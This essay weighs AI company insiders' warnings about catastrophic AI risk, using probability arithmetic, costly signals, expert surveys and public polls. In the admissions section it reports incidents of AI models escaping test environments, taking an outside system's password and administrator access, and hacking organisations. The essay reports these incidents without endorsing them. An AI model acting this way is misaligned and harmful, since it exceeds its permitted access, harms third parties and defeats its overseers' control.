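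If warning costs insiders money instead, perhaps only 10% of those who have seen nothing would do it. That gives 90 false warnings alongside the 80 true ones, so the chance of danger after a warning is 80 in 170, or about 47%. The warning raises a listener's estimate of the danger by 37 percentage points, compared with 8 in the other case.

The weight of a warning depends only on the ratio between how often insiders warn when they have seen a danger and how often they warn when they haven't. If they would warn 80% of the time either way, the estimate stays at 10%. A warning could lower the estimate only if people warned more often when there was no danger. The objection that insiders are "only saying it to sell the product" is therefore a reason to learn little from a warning, but not a reason to feel safer.

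The same calculation applies to people who reassure the public. The head of a firm that would lose sales in a slowdown might warn 20% of the time if he had seen danger and 5% of the time if he had not. If he said that all was well, the chance of danger would fall only from 10% to about 9%, because he would probably have said so even if he had seen danger.

In real life nobody knows these rates. The blog Tech Trenches tries to show that Anthropic's rate of false alarms is high by comparing the timing of its warnings with that of its launches and fundraising. It points out that co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI building itself three days after the company's confidential share filing in June. The blog admits that it cannot prove anyone timed the warnings. The coincidences are weak evidence, because Anthropic launched models, published its prospectus and listed its shares within about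 two months that autumn, so an essay on almost any date would have fallen close to one of these events.

### When a second warning adds nothing

Suppose a second insider investigates independently and, like the first, warns 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. Of the 80 true warnings, 64 would get a second one, as would 144 of the 360 false ones. A second warning would raise the chance of danger from 18% to 64 in 208, or about 31%. If the second insider always repeats the first, all 440 warnings get a second one and the chance stays at 18%. If the second insider repeats the first in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, a second warning would raise the chance to about 22%.

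Counting the number of experts who give a warning can therefore be badly misleading. Ten independent warnings of the kind that experts profit from would raise the chance of danger from 10% to over 99%, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. But they all signed the same text. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, praised its drafters for not spelling out the threats to human existence and for asking only for preparations, so that people who doubted the stronger claims could sign too. The signatures are good evidence that many employees expect AI research to speed up soon, but much weaker evidence that each of them fears extinction.

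Some of the most alarming warnings come from people with close personal ties. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or of the overthrow of the government. It also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought AI systems emerging from a cycle of self-improvement could easily overpower human civilisation. The two are married, though their jobs let them see inside different companies.

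### Admissions and sacrifices

Courts have long recognised that people rarely tell lies that harm themselves. American federal courts generally refuse second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for a statement against interest, which is a statement so damaging to the absent speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Anthropic's share filing describes specific past incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of the company's models escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system, changed its settings and accessed someone's personal data. These disclosures are much stronger evidence than the general warning of catastrophe in the same filing, because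 lawyers list every risk they can think of, but a company can be sued for inventing or hiding a past event.

A company also gives up less by admitting something that is about to come out anyway. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. OpenAI had admitted nine days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, so rivals were already under pressure to check their records.

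The policy advocate Nathan Calvin adds that Anthropic then wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as "evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from the letter. The company admitted an unwelcome fact and then gave an interpretation that suited it. An admitted fact deserves more trust than the explanation that comes with it.

A sacrifice, like an admission, can be evidence of sincerity. Economists call an act a costly signal when it shows sincerity because an insincere person would not do it. For this to work, the sacrifice must be larger than what an insincere person would gain from it. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $2 billion in sales, while a reputation for caution brings in $3 billion. A company that cares nothing for safety would delay too. If the reputation is worth only $1 billion, only companies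 that value the extra safety at more than $1 billion will delay, so outsiders can learn from the delay that the company values safety.

### Who becomes an insider, and what outsiders can check

The calculations above assume that insiders warn because of what they saw inside, but some of them were worried before they arrived. People who expect danger may prefer to join a company known for safety. If enough of them do, most of its staff will be worried even if nobody has learned anything there. Samuel Marks has remarked that senior people at Anthropic are generally more concerned, which could be because they see more. But they include the founders, who left OpenAI intending to be more careful and so were concerned before Anthropic had built a model. Likewise, people who think the danger is exaggerated are more likely to join companies that dismiss it.

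Changes of mind are better evidence, because selection cannot easily explain why someone becomes more worried while in the same job. In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought slowing down was untenable, but in September he called for it, after AI had sped up his company's research. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

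Outsiders have trouble checking any of this, because insiders see models before the public does. In the most thorough attempt so far, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tests. Tech Trenches reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI likely accounted for around 80% of the gain.

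Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence, saying that competitors could use it to speed up their own research. Its control over what the public saw matters because a finding of rapid progress suits a company that is selling shares. Cotra herself said that the debate needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", Mother Jones reported, and some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's word is still worth more than Anthropic's alone, because METR does not sell models.

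The probabilities insiders give for an AI catastrophe are estimates, not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The estimates also cover different outcomes, since some people count only extinction as doom and others include a loss of control over society. The useful part of an insider's warning is usually what they saw, and the percentage adds little.

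### Does a big enough danger excuse weak evidence?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so a warning can deserve attention even when it is far from proven. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and suggested that such talk helped technology firms.

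Price argues that the side whose mistake would do more harm should have to prove more. An emergency room admits many people who aren't having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is could kill them. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. If AI could kill everyone, he concludes, people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

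His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and the managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers were much closer, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

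Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, and they had an institution to hear them, which AI lacked in 2023. Boisjoly's warning also went against what his employer's biggest customer wanted to hear and could not have raised the value of anything he owned, whereas AI executives who warn may gain by it. He was asking only for a wait until warmer weather, while some of the remedies proposed for AI would cost a great deal.

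Price tells decision-makers to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". That exception often applies to AI companies, because a conflict of interest does affect credibility, as the difference between 18% and 47% shows. Whether it also changes what people should do depends on how drastic the action is. Suppose that letting inspectors into AI companies would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were above 1%, and a long worldwide halt only if it were above 30%. A warning that benefits the speaker, at 18%, would justify inspectors but not a halt, while one that goes against the speaker's interests, at 47%, would justify both. Price's low bar therefore settles the argument for modest precautions but not for drastic ones.

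He considers the objection that a low bar would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster, and answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That answer is incomplete when the claims come from the people whose credibility is in doubt, but his principle still applies to a fairly sceptical listener. Someone who put the chance of AI killing everyone at 1 in 1,000, then heard the kind of warning that is profitable to give, would end at about 2 in 1,000. With 8 billion people alive, that still means 16 million deaths on average. Only someone who started at around one in a billion could reasonably dismiss the warning, and that would require great confidence about a technology whose makers admit they do not fully control it.

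The principle is less useful when acting also carries a severe risk. Amodei fears that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and critics of the industry fear rules that leave a few companies in charge. A low bar for taking a danger seriously would apply to those dangers too. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, offer a practical response. They think the warnings are serious enough to prepare for slowing down, and they want governments to begin with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

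### What the companies have given up

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The proposal depended on Anthropic's rivals taking part, so at that point the company's conduct offered little evidence of whether the call was genuine.

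Anthropic has since slowed part of its work on its own, delaying its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

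The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that holding models back had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has moved people to safety and security mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and that some of those still to move are senior technical leaders. Those moves cost the company something every week, regardless of any benefit from publicity.

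Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic wrote in that filing that the delay could reduce its revenue and was meant to prevent theft of its models and intellectual property. Better protection against theft makes the public safer, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset, so a company with no interest in safety might have done some of the same work.

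The delay may not have cost shareholders anything. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was being added to their index, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but it makes it hard to argue that they punished Anthropic for it.

The delay may also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research carries on in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this estimate slightly too low. The group expected a longer delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in capability research. If the rule applied throughout the coming speed-up,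 it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

These forecasts are very uncertain, and they come from people who want AI research to pause as soon as possible and so have a reason to find small steps inadequate. The forecasts still illustrate how a delay can hurt a company enough to show that it is sincere, yet do almost nothing to make the world safer.

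OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns (KTVU). Customers and rivals knew that a model was missing, but nobody could know that about a training run that had not begun. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

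Two months after halting GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches pointed out that they set no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. The statement therefore requires no sacrifice from OpenAI today and is much weaker evidence than the decision to shelve the model.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", because companies were deciding case by case when to slow down. A rule announced in advance is also better evidence that a company is sincere, since the company cannot wait until slowing down would do it little harm.

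### Promises withdrawn and spending continued

Anthropic once had such a rule. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it sorted models into safety levels and promised not to release a model judged too risky until the right safeguards were in place. Other companies published similar policies, so the policy is one of the better examples of Anthropic setting a standard for its rivals.

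The company has since loosened it at least twice. In 2023 it promised to define the requirements of level 4 by the time it built a level 3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without fully defining them, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision in October 2024. The company later added that its current policy defined which capabilities would put a model at level 4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs.

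The later change matters more because it removed the unilateral commitments to slow or stop. The public now has Amodei's promise instead, which is that Anthropic will stop if it ever comes to believe it cannot build AI safely.

As Calvin describes Anthropic's earlier commitment, doubt was enough to stop the company. Amodei's promise reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic carries on until its leaders, who own billions of dollars of its shares, are convinced of the danger. Price would put the heavier burden on the people who want to carry on. However, Anthropic delayed its next model in November although no rule required it to, so dropping the commitment has not stopped it from slowing down.

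Its spending shows no similar restraint. Mowshowitz calculated that in October the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it was not short of money, even with roughly $800 billion of computing to pay for. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). That is a small share for a company that warns of catastrophe, even allowing that the figure predates the pacing essays and the transfers of staff, and that safety research may need less computing than training does.

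The political scientist David Karpf (2026) wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Postponing the share sale would not by itself have slowed any research, but it would have been an unusually clear signal of sincerity, because a company that was warning mainly to raise its share price would have had no reason to do it.

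### Amodei's answer to Calvin

Calvin raised nine of Anthropic's actions with Amodei in October, after a draft bill leaked in which the company proposed overriding parts of state AI law. Besides the policy change and the deals for computing power, he listed its work on its own chips, its heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and its report that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. He also objected to a weaker "compliance framework", written alongside Anthropic's safety policy, that set no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

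Amodei replied at length and thanked Calvin for the scrutiny. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei called the chips, the computing and the automated research ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the bill, the letter to Congress and a remark about not being able to do safety "from second place".

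He then gave his own list of choices from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's. Some pass the test for a costly signal better than others:

- Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them. The company gets little publicity for this, though it also has a legal reason to avoid helping anyone to build a weapon.
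- It backed SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and says that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A company that expected never to face such rules would have risked little by this, but SB 53 became law and binds Anthropic.
- Its support for keeping advanced chips from China annoyed business partners on whom it depends. The controls also hold back Chinese competitors, so an insincere company might want them too.
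- Its dispute with the government in February could have done serious damage to the company. That shows it will pay for a principle, but the principle concerned surveillance and weapons, so the dispute says little about whether its leaders expect AI to escape human control.

Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive and does not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he believes that other considerations, which the public could not see, forced Anthropic to make several of them. That weakens the choices as signals, because a forced choice shows nothing about a company's motives.

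Amodei's weakest reply is about flexibility. Flexibility lets a careful company respond to facts that nobody foresaw, but it also lets a careless one keep going, and the two look the same until they face a hard case. Anthropic may face one in January, when it has to decide whether its progress on safety is good enough to start the training run it postponed.

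## Whether experts with and without industry ties disagree

Anthropic's choices are evidence about a few people at one company. By comparing experts who have a stake in AI with those who don't, surveys can test the broader suspicion that such a stake drives expert opinion. A stake can push an expert either to warn or to reassure, so a gap in either direction would fit the suspicion. The reasons for a gap therefore matter more than whether one exists.

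### The 2023 survey

In the best-known survey, from autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. It asked them how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

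About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Fear of extinction was thus common well beyond the executives who had signed the statement that May. Because these headline figures combine university and company authors, they don't show whether a researcher's employer made a difference.

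The wording of the survey's questions also changed the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which machines would have an even chance of beating humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by certain years. The even-odds date was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. A gap between two groups of experts therefore means little unless both answered the same question.

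### Trust in the companies

The clearest split by employer comes from a 2024 survey by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences, how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or none, compared with 39% of those at private companies (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*).

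Company experts and professors had similar views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively, but company experts had more confidence in companies like their own. They were therefore not just more trusting in general. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but so would company staff seeing safeguards that professors cannot see, or people who distrust companies choosing to work at universities. Even among company experts, nearly four in ten lacked confidence in companies.

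A gap of this size also appears where money is an unlikely explanation. In the same survey, 53% of male experts and 30% of female experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI. That gap of 23 percentage points is slightly larger than the 21-point gap between university and company experts on trust.

University experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios about what AI might do in the next ten years. The academics saw less risk and more benefit. People can therefore be optimistic about AI without working for a company, although academics who have built their careers on AI also have a stake in it.

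### How many researchers fear extinction most

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The paper concluded that AI researchers are much more "normal" than public debate suggests.

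This result does not contradict the 2023 survey. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it put worries about keeping AI under human control (4%) and about people losing their power to decide (1%) in separate categories. Adding all three gives about 8% at most, since one answer could count in more than one category.

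Each team tended to ask a question that favoured the kind of risk it was interested in. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that an organisation focused on existential risk had run the 2023 survey, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They study science and society, and want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Their question could not show how many people thought extinction was a serious possibility but worried more about something else.

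They found mostly small differences by employer. Researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4% at universities) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and less likely to name environmental damage. The reported differences did not include extinction.

One survey question is a good test of whether industry ties affect researchers' views, because AI companies have an obvious interest in the answer. They train their models on huge amounts of text and images, and getting permission for all of it would cost them a great deal. Yet 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission from the creators, almost the same as the 47% of academics.

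Researchers' views differed more by what they expected of the technology than by where they worked. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work, was inevitable. In that group, 5% named existential risk or loss of control as their main worry, compared with 1% of researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

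### "Industry" can mean very different jobs

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Severin Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and found most of his safety researchers through one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

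| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but there were fewer than 20 of them, and the gap would disappear if about five had each answered one step lower. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else was more than five times as wide. However, safety researchers have career interests of their own, and there were only about ten of them in the sample, most from the same fellowship.

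"Industry" in these surveys covers anybody who works on AI for a business, including engineers who build fraud detectors for banks. The suspicion is about a much smaller group, the staff of frontier AI companies, and most surveys include too few of them to analyse separately.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, of whom seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Most of those at frontier companies saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the interviewees at the companies took the possibility seriously and said their companies discussed it regularly. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, and most of the interviewees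 with little concern about the risk were academics.

Staff at frontier AI companies were more worried about catastrophe than academics were, whereas other industry experts were slightly less worried. Combining the two industry groups could therefore hide a large difference between frontier staff and professors.

The interviewees also described incentives on both sides. Sceptics pointed out that frontier companies answer to investors and so gain by exaggerating what their AI can do. Academics answer to peer reviewers, who reward criticism. One PhD student said that anyone who raised these scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a frontier researcher thought that academics feared losing funding. If they were right, professors' doubts are as subject to professional pressure as company researchers' fears.

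Experts outside frontier companies also fear serious harm. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Only nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies, compared with 102 at universities.

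A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A single severe hurricane can cost that much, so these figures are not forecasts of extinction, although they sound more alarming than the 5% median of 2023. The panellists also agreed to rate AI risks over three rounds, so they probably took the subject more seriously than most researchers do.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that some panellists might have commercial or policy interests, but argued that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them together limits the influence of any one person's interest. This works if the panellists' interests differ, because their effects partly cancel out, but it cannot remove the effect of an interest that most of the panel shares, such as a career spent studying AI risk.

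### Anthropic's staff and an outside panel

In October 2026, the month its share filing became public, Anthropic published a comparison of its staff with American adults. It had surveyed 1,334 employees in August, while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

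The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median forecast was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

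The 2030 and 2050 dates are answers to different questions, so they don't by themselves show that insiders and outsiders disagree. An AI could make a single great discovery in biology and still be a poor accountant, so the same person could consistently give both dates. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, a forecaster with those numbers would not reach a 50% chance of AGI until around 2057.

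The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, so their answers were partly forecasts of other people's opinions. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, after a blogger showed that it had misdescribed an earlier such question. Neither the institute's AGI question nor Anthropic's question about discoveries was about harm, so the difference between the answers is not direct evidence of whether insiders exaggerate the danger.

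The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions and mostly have no professional stake in AI. Their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. If careers in AI made people more bullish about it, the experts should have been more bullish than the superforecasters.

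Anthropic's staff may also have been right to expect faster progress than outsiders did. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured about 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Insiders who had already used the model would have known that the forecast was low.

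Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of adults. Employees' access to better models could still explain this gap, although TecnoAndroid argued that the two groups would then have disagreed about the present as well. People who have watched several models develop from the inside learn how fast they improve as well as how good they are today.

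Experience with AI explains some of the difference. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI at work, 28% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 56% of regular users and 96% of Anthropic's staff. The 40-point gap between regular users and Anthropic's staff could come from the staff's knowledge of unreleased models, from the company hiring people who already believed in the technology, or from staff owning shares whose value depends on that belief.

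Public arguments about AI risk show the same agreement about the present and disagreement about the future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about human extinction mostly agreed on current facts, but disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it. Financial interest can bias predictions more easily than claims about current facts, because nobody can check predictions yet. But knowledge and prior belief can influence predictions just as easily, and researchers cannot separate the three using only a transcript.

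### Who joins, who answers and what they have read

A survey can show a large gap between company researchers and others because people tend to join companies that share their beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 new researchers expect AI to transform the world. If 30% of those believers and 5% of the rest join frontier companies, the companies hire 60 believers and 40 others. A survey would find that 60% of company researchers expect a transformation, compared with about 16% of everyone else, before any of them had received a salary or shares. Some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that "deep believers" do leave universities for frontier companies.

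Most people invited to these studies didn't take part. The response rate was 7.6% for the University College London survey and about 10% for Field's, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited to the interviews participated. If 10% of researchers are very worried about AI and they are twice as likely as others to answer, about 18% of responses will come from them. This bias probably doesn't cancel out in a comparison by employer, because company researchers who have signed confidentiality agreements may be reluctant to answer, especially if they are worried.

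*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who answered questions both before and after a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the risk beforehand was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, which shows how much the results depend on who attends. The 25 who worked or studied in academia did not differ significantly from the other 64.

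Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with the main ideas of safety research. Among his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may seek the arguments out. At Harvard, the median estimate rose to about 70% after the event, which suggests that hearing the arguments has some effect, but the attendees had chosen to come and there was no comparison group.

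Staff at frontier AI companies discuss arguments about AI's dangers at work far more than most professors do. If a survey found them more afraid of AI than professors, part of the difference might come from those discussions rather than from their shares in the companies.

### The comparison nobody has made

The surveys show that fear of AI and enthusiasm for it don't come only from people whom AI companies pay, since university researchers, Delphi panellists and superforecasters hold versions of both. But the surveys cannot show whether having a stake in the industry has changed anyone's opinion.

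To find out whether experts with and without industry ties disagree, and why, an outside body would have to ask many frontier company staff and similar researchers elsewhere the same question about the danger in the same month. It would need to record what they work on, how much safety research they have read and roughly how much company stock they own, then question them again after some change jobs. If researchers were already worried before they joined a company and stayed equally worried after leaving, differences in who joins would explain most of the gap. If their answers changed when they joined and changed back when they left, something about working there was affecting them.

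Tracking experts' views as they change jobs would not isolate the effect of money, because a new job also brings inside knowledge and the influence of colleagues. Anthropic's share sale offers a way to separate these effects. The company surveyed its staff three months before the listing, and some employees held far more stock than others. A second survey could show whether large shareholders' answers had shifted more than those of colleagues with similar jobs and little stock. OpenAI's staff could serve as a comparison until their company goes public. Anthropic's first survey focused on AI's abilities and its effect on the economy, so somebody would have to add questions about extinction before OpenAI's listing.

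## How the public responds to mixed signals

Most people will never examine an unreleased AI model, so they judge its dangers largely by what others tell them. When the people who build AI also warn that it could kill everyone, a listener can ask whether the danger is real, whether the speaker deserves trust, and whether anybody should act. Commentators often confuse these questions, treating fear of AI as a sign of trust in the executives who warn about it, or distrust of those executives as a sign of disbelief in the danger.

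In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Because 73% and 74% add up to 147%, at least 47% must have been both worried and distrustful. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% distrusted the leaders and supported the standards.

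### How many people believe it

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, starting the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

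Other pollsters asked about the same fear in different words. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October and asked them to rate several possible consequences of AI; a third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

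| Poll | Broad answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, September | 63% see at least a moderate risk | 37% see a significant risk or near certainty |
| Quinnipiac, September | 73% are at least somewhat concerned | 38% are very concerned |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | | 33% see a high risk |

Headlines usually quote the broad answers, which differ by ten points. The strong answers differ much less, ranging from 33% to 38%. So it seems that roughly a third of Americans take the danger of extinction very seriously and another third think it possible. Landymore's headline goes too far, since someone who calls a risk moderate may not be terrified.

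Concern is also weaker than belief. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 could reasonably be very concerned, and one who puts it at 1 in 3 could have given the same answer. Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, which is true in the sense that they don't rule it out.

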